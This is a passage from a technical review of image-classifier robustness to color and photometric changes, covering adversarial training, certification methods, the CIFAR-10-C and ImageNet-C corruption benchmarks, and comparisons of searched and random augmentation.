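Generalized training loses some of the pixel robustness it starts with. Under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of pixel-norm attacks, the CIFAR-10 networks score 38.7% with random orders and 41.9% with learned ones, compared with 49.2% for pixel-norm training alone. On ImageNet, the score is 20.9%, compared with 28.9% for pixel-norm training alone.

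*TaFD* (2026), a later proposal for withstanding both pixel-norm attacks and color and shape changes, argues that the two make conflicting demands on training. Pixel-norm attacks mostly alter fine texture, while color and shape changes alter the image on a large scale. Hsiung and colleagues' results fit this view, since pixel-norm training lowered accuracy under the five controls and training on those controls lowered accuracy under pixel-norm attacks.

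The conflict may be avoidable. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition networks on images that an attack has first edited visibly and then altered with small pixel changes. Adding the pixel changes to training did not reduce robustness to the paper's own visible edits when those were tested on their own. However, faces and style edits differ greatly from hue shifts on ImageNet, and the visible edits were part of the training throughout.

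*StyleAT* attacks with the visible edit first, an order that was also more damaging in tests by Hsiung and colleagues. Against their ImageNet network trained on pixel-norm attacks, changing the contrast and then adding pixel noise succeeded on 58.2% of images, compared with 48.8% for the reverse order. When the noise comes last, the search can fit it to the image the classifier receives.

### Stronger searches within the same limits

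The composite attack misses many harmful combinations. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) let the attacker use the same control more than once. To stay within the original limits, they divide each control's range among its uses, so two rotations of up to 5 degrees replace one of up to 10. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for sequences that fool the network while changing the image little, by repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones found so far.

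This raised the success rate against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 35.5% to 49.1%. In an ImageNet example, the success rate rose from 23.8% to 35.5% when rotation and saturation were each used twice, making the sequence five steps long instead of three.

Some of this gain may come from added blur rather than from finding worse settings. Each rotation recomputes the pixels by averaging neighbors, so two small rotations blur a picture more than one large rotation of the same total angle. Repeating a control can therefore produce images that a single use can't. Either way, a better search could lower the 66% that generalized training reaches on CIFAR-10.

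### Proving that no hue shift works

Certification avoids the problem of weak searches because it aims to prove that no setting within the limits changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that testing many settings of even a single parameter doesn't prove a classifier is robust to the settings between them. A classifier that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still be wrong somewhere in between.

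Their method, Semantify-NN, turns the color change into an extra layer at the front of the network. Neural networks commonly use the function $\sigma_i(h)=\max(h-i,0)$, which is flat up to $i$ and then rises. Mohapatra and colleagues measure hue from 0 to 6, so each unit is 60 degrees. The red part of a fully saturated color is then

$$1-\sigma_1(h)+\sigma_2(h)+\sigma_4(h)-\sigma_5(h).$$

At $h=1.5$, a yellow-green, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero, and the result is $1-0.5=0.5$. At $h=3$, cyan, it is $1-2+1=0$. Green and blue have similar formulas. For a fixed photograph, the extended network's only input is a single number, the hue shift, and existing verification software can calculate bounds on its outputs over a range of shifts. If the correct label's score stays above the rival's throughout that range, no shift within it can make the network choose the rival.

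Verifiers bound each layer only approximately, and the errors grow with the range of changes being checked, so Semantify-NN splits the range into pieces and certifies each one. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, splitting raised the average certified hue shift from 24 to 108 degrees. A grid search first fooled the network at 118 degrees on average, so the certified average could have been at most 10 degrees higher. Treating the hue shift as separate pixel changes instead gave a certified shift of only 0.4 degrees.

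These certificates are weaker than they may sound. The 108 degrees is an average over 200 images, so it could combine many that withstand almost any shift with many that fail at small ones. The tests used randomly chosen target labels, so a smaller shift might produce a different wrong label. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60 to 70% accurate on unaltered images.

Mohapatra and colleagues also trained a network that classifies German traffic signs on hue-shifted images. Its average certified shift rose only from 139 to 144 degrees. The network had little room to improve, since even before the extra training it took a shift of 143 degrees to fool it in the grid search.

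### Certifying brightness and contrast by vote

Semantify-NN has to analyze every layer of a network, which becomes difficult when the network is large. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. The usual version adds noise to the pixels, and *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, explains that its guarantees cover additive perturbations. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead randomizes the brightness or contrast of the whole image.

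The proof for brightness rests on the fact that adding $b$ and then a random amount is the same as adding one random amount with a shifted average. If the attacker brightens the image by 0.4, the voters see copies whose brightness changes center on 0.4 instead of 0. The two bell curves overlap, which limits how far the vote can move. When the random amounts have standard deviation $\tau$, the winning label stays the same as long as

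$$|b|<\frac{\tau}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

$p_A$ is the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ is the runner-up's. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\tau=0.3$ and shares of 95% and 5%, the limit is $0.3\times1.645\approx0.49$, which covers a brightness change of 0.4. With shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.38, which is too small to cover that change.

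Contrast multiplies the pixel values, so combining it with brightness takes a longer proof, but the principle is the same. Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset, with 100,000 random copies of each image. The method estimates the vote shares by sampling, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Brightness could change by up to 0.4 and contrast by up to 40%.

| Change | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
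| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| Brightness | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| Contrast and brightness | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

This method makes classifiers robust to brightness with little loss of clean accuracy. The certified range includes the unchanged image, so clean accuracy must be at least as high as certified accuracy. On clean images, the ordinary networks score 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet, so the voting classifiers lose at most 1.6 and 4.4 points. This supports the idea that pixel-norm training, rather than color robustness, accounts for most of the clean accuracy lost in generalized training.

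Hsiung and colleagues found that brightness did little harm, but the ordinary networks collapse here, mainly because the limit is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Clipping may also play a part. The formula that Li and colleagues certify doesn't clip, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise to 1.3, a value that no ordinary image file can store. Clipping would also break their proof, because once brightening has turned two different pixels white, darkening them can't restore the difference, and the two steps can no longer be treated as a single step. The certificates therefore leave out the kind of lost detail that made the order of brightness and contrast matter. Semantify-NN does include clipping in its brightness and contrast layer.

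Li and colleagues also report better accuracy than ordinary networks on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two benchmarks of fixed distortions such as fog and blur. The brightness and contrast certificates don't guarantee this experimental result.

They did not certify hue, but voting would suit it well, because two hue rotations always combine into one and hue wraps around, so it is never clipped. If a classifier takes a vote over all 360 whole-degree rotations of an image, then rotating the image first by any whole number of degrees produces the same 360 copies, apart from rounding, and so the same winner. Its accuracy under such hue attacks therefore equals its clean accuracy, without any search or adversarial training. That accuracy depends on how well the underlying network recognizes objects in unnatural colors, such as green pumpkins and purple grass.

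## Does adversarial training improve accuracy on brightness, contrast and saturation corruptions?

Photometric corruptions are fixed changes to an image's brightness, contrast or saturation. In the main published tests, training against pixel-norm attacks makes a network less accurate on brightened, low-contrast and foggy images, even when it raises average accuracy across a corruption benchmark. Training against color changes usually leaves out most of the benchmark's changes because it covers only certain types and sizes of color change.

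### What the benchmarks do to an image

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation photographs. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, and each of its files holds the 10,000 test images at all five strengths, according to the dataset record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019). Brightness and contrast are among the main 15 corruptions. Saturation is one of four extras, for a total of 19 in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*.

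The software library yamle includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, and none of the listed changes affects these three corruptions. The code chooses its settings by image size. The settings for images up to 32 pixels wide should match CIFAR-10-C, and those for images at least 65 pixels wide should match ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | Operation | CIFAR-10-C, strengths 1 to 5 | ImageNet-C, strengths 1 to 5 |
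| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | Add $c$ to the HSV value | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Contrast | Multiply each channel's distance from its mean by $c$ | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Saturation | Multiply the HSV saturation by $a$, then add $b$ | ×0.3, ×0.1, ×1.5, ×2 + 0.1, ×2.5 + 0.2 | ×0.3, ×0.1, ×2, ×5 + 0.1, ×20 + 0.2 |

All results are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The brightness corruption only brightens and the contrast corruption only reduces contrast. The saturation corruption removes color at strengths 1 and 2 and adds it at strengths 3 to 5.

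The saturation formula can turn gray pixels pink. A gray pixel has no real hue, but the software assigns it a hue of 0, which is red, so adding 0.2 to the saturation of a mid-gray pixel produces a dull pink of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40. The contrast formula can also tint grays, because it shrinks each channel toward that channel's own mean. In a photograph whose red channel averages 0.6 and whose other channels average 0.4, a contrast factor of 0.4 turns mid-gray into 0.56, 0.44 and 0.44.

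### The same word for two different operations

Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks on "contrast" changes, but they multiply every stored pixel value by one factor, which is closer to changing the exposure. With a tone curve exponent of 1/2.2, multiplying stored values by 0.75 gives the photograph the camera would have taken with about 53% of the light. The benchmark's contrast corruption instead pulls pixel values toward the image's mean, so the picture fades without getting darker.

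Take an image with just three gray pixels, at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Its mean is 0.50.

| Operation | Dark pixel | Middle pixel | Light pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Multiply by 0.75 (contrast in training) | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark contrast, 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Benchmark contrast, 0.15 | 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| Benchmark contrast, 0.05 | 0.485 | 0.50 | 0.515 |
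| Benchmark brightness, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark brightness, 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Multiplying pixel values by 0.75 shrinks the gap between the dark and light pixels from 0.60 to 0.45, and so does the benchmark's contrast change with a factor of 0.75. The benchmark's values are higher by a constant 0.125, which is a quarter of the mean. Hsiung and colleagues' attack can imitate the benchmark by multiplying by 0.75 and then adding 0.125 with its brightness control, at least in images whose three channels have the same mean.

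The brightness adjustment in training adds the same amount to every color channel, while the benchmark raises the HSV value and keeps hue and saturation fixed. The two operations match only for grays. At a strength of 0.1, the benchmark changes an orange pixel with values 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.90, 0.45 and 0.225. Adding 0.1 to every channel gives 0.90, 0.50 and 0.30, which is paler. The saturation control could correct this for one pixel by multiplying saturation by 1.125, but a darker pixel would need a larger factor.

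### Which strengths fall inside the trained limits?

With these approximations, Hsiung and colleagues' limits cover 7 of the 30 settings in the table of operations.

- **Brightness:** the limit of 0.2 covers the first four strengths of CIFAR-10-C and the first two of ImageNet-C.
- **Contrast:** the lowest factor in training is 0.7, so only the mildest setting of CIFAR-10-C fits. Every ImageNet-C setting cuts contrast to 0.4 or less.
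- **Saturation:** the factors in training run from 0.7 to 1.3, and no benchmark setting falls in that range.

The other color families do no better. Hue rotation doesn't change saturation or value, so it can't produce any of these corruptions. ACE's curves keep black at 0 and white at 1, so they can't reproduce the benchmark's brightness corruption, which lightens black, or its contrast corruption, which turns white gray.

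ReColorAdv can change brightness and contrast, but only within tight limits. Brightening a mid-gray by 0.05 raises its CIELUV lightness by about 5 units, just inside the original limit of 6. Brightening it by 0.10 raises the lightness by about 10 units, which fits only within the doubled limit of 12 that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi also tried. Even the mildest contrast setting moves the dark pixel in the three-pixel example by about 9 units.

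Pixel-norm training with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) doesn't fully cover even the mildest brightness setting, 0.05. Any effect it has on these corruptions therefore comes from generalizing beyond the perturbations used in training.

### What pixel-norm training does to each corruption

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel-norm attacks. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) followed up in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* and also reported clean accuracy. Their figures below are averages over the five strengths. The last row shows a network trained on random Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel separately by an amount drawn from a bell curve.

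| Training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Shot noise | Glass blur | All corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 94.9% | 82.3% | 90.0% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 77.3% |
| Pixel-norm | 87.3% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Random noise | 93.7% | 92.4% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 82.9% |

Pixel-norm training raises overall average accuracy by almost 4 points because of gains on noise and blur, but it lowers accuracy by 8 points on brightness, 5 on contrast and 17 on fog.

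The pixel-norm-trained network is less accurate than the ordinary network on brightened images because its clean accuracy is 9 points lower. Brightening reduces its accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for the ordinary network.

The size of the accuracy loss on contrast is uncertain. Ford and colleagues report the same 77.0% for the pixel-norm-trained network, but 92.2% for their ordinary network, which has the same architecture as the one that scored 82.3%. Two ordinary training runs seem to differ by 10 points, so pixel-norm training may lower accuracy by anywhere from 5 to 15 points. The two papers report very similar results for fog.

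Ford and colleagues also give the accuracy at each strength:

| Strength | Contrast: ordinary | Contrast: pixel-norm | Fog: ordinary | Fog: pixel-norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.7% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 84.6% | 94.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 82.1% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 76.4% | 91.7% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% | 44.2% |

At strength 1 the gap is about 8 points, no larger than on clean images. By strength 5 it grows to 30 points on contrast and 32 on fog, so pixel-norm training does additional harm when contrast is low.

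Fog behaves like the contrast corruption because it also reduces contrast. The code adds a random cloud pattern, scaled by a strength $c$, and then multiplies the image by $m/(m+c)$, where $m$ is its brightest value. At the strongest CIFAR-10-C setting, $c=1.5$, an image with $m=1$ keeps only 40% of its original contrast under the cloud.

Neither paper reports results for the saturation corruption. The closest evidence is Hsiung and colleagues' saturation control, which did less harm than their other controls but varies saturation within much narrower limits than the benchmark does.

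### Why studies disagree about the average

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that pixel-norm training can strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C. This contradicts Ford and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10-C, as the paper notes, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that a variant of adversarial training helped on a smaller version of ImageNet-C. These results differ on the average over all corruptions, but the paper finds the worst losses on fog and contrast, the same two corruptions that Ford and colleagues single out.

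That average depends partly on how one calculates it. The benchmark's usual summary, mean corruption error, divides a model's error on each corruption by a baseline model's error and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}.$$

Here $E_{k,s}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on corruption $k$ at strength $s$, $f_0$ is the baseline and $K$ is the number of corruptions. Dividing by the baseline's error magnifies losses on corruptions where that error is low. Pixel-norm training raises the error on brightness from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, and lowers the error on shot noise from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. The gain on shot noise is almost twice the loss on brightness in percentage points, but the two ratios average well above 1. Yin and colleagues score the pixel-norm-trained network at 108 by this measure, which is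 worse than the ordinary network's 100, even though the pixel-norm-trained network has higher average accuracy.

The size of the training attack also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) finds that pixel-norm training with a well-chosen limit is a strong baseline for corruptions and improves both accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). A limit of 8/255 may be too large, since it lowers clean accuracy so much. Even if a better limit raises average accuracy across corruptions, accuracy on contrast and fog could still fall.

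File format also affects the results, because Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as JPEG files and JPEG compression adds small errors of its own. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with one trained on images with added random noise, testing both on corruptions applied in memory and on the JPEG files. When the corruptions were applied in memory, noise training lowered average accuracy on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. On the JPEG files, average accuracy was 35.9% without noise training and 35.8% with it. Noise training presumably helps with the compression errors, which hides the harm it does on contrast. Those errors matter most when the corruption leaves little of the picture, as when a contrast factor of 0.05 squeezes the full range of 256 stored levels into about 13.

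### Why it helps with noise

Ford and colleagues offer a geometric reason for the gains on noise. Imagine a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat surface. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the distance from the clean image to the nearest misclassified one is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image lies much farther away, at $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, because small random changes to 3,072 values add up.

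Pixel-norm training pushes the nearest error farther from the image. If it doubled $d$ in this example, the error rate under the same noise would fall from 1% to about 2 in a million. Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that this prediction was close for most test images.

The argument doesn't extend to contrast. Noise moves an image in a random direction, and very few random directions lead straight to the decision boundary. A contrast corruption always moves the image toward a flat, uniform color, so the distance to the nearest error is of little help in predicting how the classifier will do far along that path.

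### The spatial-frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues propose an explanation for the losses. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while natural images consist mostly of low ones. A network trained on noisy images can therefore avoid much of the noise by relying on broad patterns instead of fine detail, but it then becomes more vulnerable to corruptions that alter those patterns, such as fog and contrast changes.

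They tested this in several ways:

- They added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, always at the same total size. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The pixel-norm-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest.
- They added random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained with pixel-norm attacks or random noise. In high bands the result reversed.
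- They put a filter in front of a network that had neither kind of training. A low-pass filter keeps only broad patterns and a high-pass filter removes the broadest ones.

The filters give the best evidence, because they change which frequencies the network can use without training it on noise. The ImageNet results were:

| Network | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
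| No filter | 76.2% | 69.8% | 44.5% | 57.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8% | 62.1% | 34.7% | 40.3% |
| High-pass filter | 75.0% | 69.2% | 49.1% | 64.6% |

The mild high-pass filter removed little more than each image's average color and lowest spatial frequencies. It lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point but raised accuracy by 5 points on contrast and 7 on fog, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, however, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on both corruptions.

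Another experiment by Yin and colleagues went against the frequency explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. Accuracy at the strongest fog setting fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequencies were all that mattered. They suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because these carry most of the information in natural images.

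Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as well as its training method. When they trained networks with a penalty that changes this sensitivity, accuracy on robustness tests improved, so frequency sensitivity seems to matter for robustness. Noise training is only one of the causes of that sensitivity.

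### Is contrast loss really a low-frequency change?

The formula for the contrast corruption suggests a simpler explanation. The change it makes to a pixel $x$ in a channel with mean $m$ is

$$\big(m+c(x-m)\big)-x=-(1-c)(x-m).$$

This is a faint negative of the image. It has mostly low frequencies because the image does, but it weakens every wave pattern in the image by the same factor, including fine stripes. Random noise with matching frequencies instead adds new patterns and leaves the old ones at full strength.

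Training on pixel changes may make a network ignore faint differences of any kind. An attack at 8/255 can move two pixels toward each other by 8/255 each, so it can erase any difference of up to 16/255, or about 0.06. A contrast factor of 0.75 shrinks only original differences below 0.08 to that size. A factor of 0.15 shrinks all differences below 0.42 to that size, including most of the edges in a typical photograph. The network may therefore ignore much of the detail in a low-contrast image.

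This would explain why the gap widens sharply at high strengths, and why training on fog-like noise made fog worse. It also fits the brightness results better than the frequency explanation does. Brightening leaves the differences between pixels intact until the pixels reach white, and it barely affected the pixel-norm-trained network. The frequency explanation predicts that brightening would be particularly harmful, because adding the same amount everywhere is the lowest-frequency change possible.

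The evidence is mixed. Hsiung and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained against pixel-norm attacks, lost 10 points of accuracy when an attacker chose the worst brightness change for each image. But that attacker could also darken images, which the benchmark never does, and the experiment used a different network. The thresholds calculated here also would not apply directly to a network that first rescales each image to a standard contrast, because rescaling would undo some of the fading. A direct test would be to train networks at several pixel-norm limits and check whether the contrast at which they fail rises in proportion to the limit.

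### Would color training or perceptual training do better?

In their main experiments, Hsiung and colleagues test their networks with attacks found by search, not with the fixed corruptions of ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. Still, networks trained with generalized adversarial training are unlikely to be much more accurate on those corruptions than on clean images, since corruptions rarely make images easier to classify.

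On ImageNet, generalized training gives 60.0% accuracy on clean images. It would almost certainly do worse on the brightness corruption than Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, which averages 69.8% there. The ordinary network averages 44.5% on contrast, so generalized training could improve accuracy on that corruption. But most of the possible gain is at the higher strengths, which cut contrast to 0.2 or less, far outside the limits used in training.

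On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has almost no room to improve accuracy on these corruptions. Ordinary networks already average 95% on brightness, 90% on fog and between 82% and 92% on contrast, while generalized training gives about 82% accuracy on clean images.

Recolor training is more promising because it lowers clean accuracy so little. Random changes are another option, since Li and colleagues' voting classifiers outperformed ordinary networks on both benchmarks.

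Perceptual adversarial training protected well against ReColorAdv but does badly when brightness and contrast change by larger amounts. Hsiung and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, one using changes in its own activations and the other using changes in the activations of AlexNet, an older network.

| Training | Clean | Brightness + contrast + pixel | Five controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
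| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| Pixel-norm | 87.0% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Generalized, learned order | 82.1% | 32.5% | 66.6% |

Under the five controls, both perceptually trained networks do worse than the pixel-norm-trained one and much worse than the ordinary one.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* uses a faster, approximate form of perceptual training and reports higher average accuracy on fixed corruptions than pixel-norm training, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. The gains add to those from other methods, such as AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each image. These results are again averages over many corruptions, so noise and blur may account for most of the improvement.

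### Results with newer models

The 2019 experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Yin and colleagues also improved ordinary training with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of random image changes. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 96.4% on brightness, 95.3% on contrast and 94.6% on fog, and its clean accuracy rose slightly to 96.9%. Before training, they removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations, though related operations that stretch an image's tones may have remained.

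Among the 36 larger models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested in 2025, DINOv2-G had the lowest overall failure rate, at 10.3%. That figure is an average across six categories of change, including ImageNet-C. Swinv2-L-384, which had conventional supervised training, had a rate of 16.8%, and supervised models averaged 34.3%.

In their separate test of random color changes, DINOv2-G failed on only 0.8% of contrast changes, but those changes are far easier than the ones in ImageNet-C. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost about 42% of its correct answers on ImageNet-C contrast, roughly 15 times the failure rate of the ResNet50 in the random test. DINOv2-G's result is therefore poor evidence of how well it would classify a photograph with only 5% of its contrast left.

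## Is searching for the worst color change better than drawing changes at random?

The few experiments that fairly compare searching for the worst change with random augmentation mostly find that searching works slightly better on ordinary photographs, as long as it covers only a few settings. Searching also takes much more computation. None of these experiments tests color changes alone, so the answer for color is partly inferred.

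### What each objective should give

Random augmentation minimizes an average over the family:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim P}\big[L(\theta,T_\varphi(x),y)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution from which training draws the settings $\varphi$. If the test changes also come from $P$, the average is exactly what training should minimize, and with unlimited data and perfect optimization no search could do better than random draws.

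Real test changes may follow a different distribution, though. Suppose classifier A mislabels 2% of images at 60 of the 61 whole-degree hue shifts from −30 to +30, but 80% at the remaining one. Classifier B mislabels the same 6% of images at every shift. Under uniform random shifts, A is right 96.7% of the time and B 94%, so training for average accuracy would favor A. An attacker who chooses the shift can reduce A's accuracy to at most 20%, while B's stays at 94%. B is also better for a camera that produces the bad shift in more than about 5% of its photographs.

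Random draws can also miss rare harmful settings. Over 200 passes through the data, an image receives each of the 61 shifts about three times. But if only one setting in 10,000 is harmful, the image has a 2% chance of receiving it in those 200 passes. Searching should therefore matter more for a family with many parameters, such as ACE, which has 192, than for a single hue angle.

### What the search costs

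Each gradient step in the search adds one forward and backward pass to every training step, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as long. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) timed one pass through ImageNet for a ResNet-18 on a single graphics processor.

| Training | Seconds per pass | Relative to ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2,669 | 1.0 |
| AugMix (random mixtures) | 3,622 | 1.4 |
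| AugMax (searched mixtures) | 5,264 | 2.0 |
| Pixel-norm adversarial training | 37,162 | 13.9 |

AugMax needs much less computation than pixel-norm training because it takes at most five steps on ImageNet and stops as soon as the network mislabels the image.

Searching for the worst change doesn't have to lower clean accuracy either. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, pixel-norm training cut clean accuracy from 78.0% to 60.9%, while AugMax left it at 78.5%. The family of changes and the limits on them seem to matter more here than whether training uses a search.

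### Searching over mixtures of random changes

AugMix makes three altered copies of an image, each with one to three random operations such as a shift or a shear. It blends the copies with random weights and then blends the result with the original. AugMax draws the operations the same way but uses gradients to find the blending weights that raise the loss most. With three copies, it searches over only four numbers. Both methods leave out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, so neither trains directly on brightness or contrast changes.

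Wang and colleagues' largest reported gains over AugMix are 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C. But these gains also include the effect of a new normalization layer, DuBIN, which rescales the network's internal signals separately for clean and altered images, and partly for each individual image. A simpler layer, DuBN, only rescales them separately for clean and altered images. For one network, Wang and colleagues tested random and searched mixtures with each layer, repeating every run three times.

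| Layer | Test | Random mixtures | Searched mixtures | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DuBN | CIFAR-10-C | 89.1% | 89.6% | 0.5 |
| DuBN | CIFAR-100-C | 64.1% | 65.1% | 1.0 |
| DuBIN | CIFAR-10-C | 89.7% | 90.7% | 0.9 |
| DuBIN | CIFAR-100-C | 65.0% | 66.4% | 1.3 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded figures, and the smallest is within the variation between runs. The comparison also gives each method the same number of passes rather than the same training time, which favors the slower method. On ImageNet-C, the search and the new layer together added only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. All these figures are averages over 15 corruptions, so they don't show results for brightness and contrast separately from those for noise and blur.

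Searching over more settings lowered accuracy. In a variant called AdvMix, Wang and colleagues drew five random sets of strengths for the operations, such as rotation angles, and kept the most damaging set. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 56.9%, compared with 62.7% for plain AugMix, and clean accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.4%. A second variant, which also searched the blending weights and added a spatial attack, scored 38.7% on CIFAR-100-C, about 10 points below ordinary training.

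Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. A single uniform draw averages half the maximum strength. If damage grows steadily with strength, the worst of five draws averages five-sixths of the maximum, so the network rarely trains on a mild change. A search over brightness would probably have the same problem, since the worst setting will often lie near one of the limits.

### Searching inside the network

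Shu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, searched over a network's internal signals instead of the image. Each layer of a network produces many channels, and earlier work on style transfer had found that the mean and variance of these channels carry much of an image's style. Their method, adversarial batch normalization (AdvBN), changes a channel's values $f$ with mean $\mu$ to

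$$\delta_\sigma(f-\mu)+\delta_\mu\,\mu,$$

and uses gradient steps to find the most damaging multipliers $\delta_\sigma$ and $\delta_\mu$. If a channel has values of 1, 2 and 3, multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 turn them into 2.5, 3 and 3.5. At the strength that worked best, the multipliers could range from −0.1 to 2.1, so the search could flatten a channel completely.

AdvBN acts after the network's second stage, where channels respond to patterns as well as colors, so its changes only loosely resemble contrast and color changes in an image. If this formula were applied to the stored red, green and blue values, it would include the contrast corruption of ImageNet-C. It could also tint grays by raising one channel's mean more than another's.

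Shu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet photographs altered with 20 Instagram filters. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. MoEx, the closest method to a random version of AdvBN, gives an image the channel statistics of another image.

| Training | Corruption error (lower is better) | Accuracy on filtered photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 67.2% |
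| AutoAugment | 72.1 | 70.1% |
| AutoAugment + AdvBN | 68.6 | 71.1% |
| CutMix | 74.7 | 70.3% |
| CutMix + MoEx | 74.8 | 70.0% |
| CutMix + AdvBN | 72.1 | 70.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the two AutoAugment networks, because they were fine-tuned for equally long. AdvBN lowered the corruption error by 3.5 but raised accuracy on filtered photos by only 1 point, whereas AutoAugment had already added 2.9 points there without searching for the worst change. Clean accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

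This pair shows what AdvBN adds to random image changes, but not whether random multipliers would have done as well. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Shu and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of computer-generated traffic scenes, then tested them in other weather, seasons and light. MoEx and AdvBN got the same number of training steps. On a 100-point scale of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, AdvBN scored higher than MoEx in 16 of the 18 changed conditions, and by an average of 2.4 points over all 18 (calculated from the paper's table). When networks trained on a city in spring were tested on the same city at night, AdvBN scored 55.4, MoEx 51.8 and ordinary training 49.7. This is decent evidence for searching, although MoEx differs from AdvBN in more than the lack of a search.

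### Searches without a random baseline

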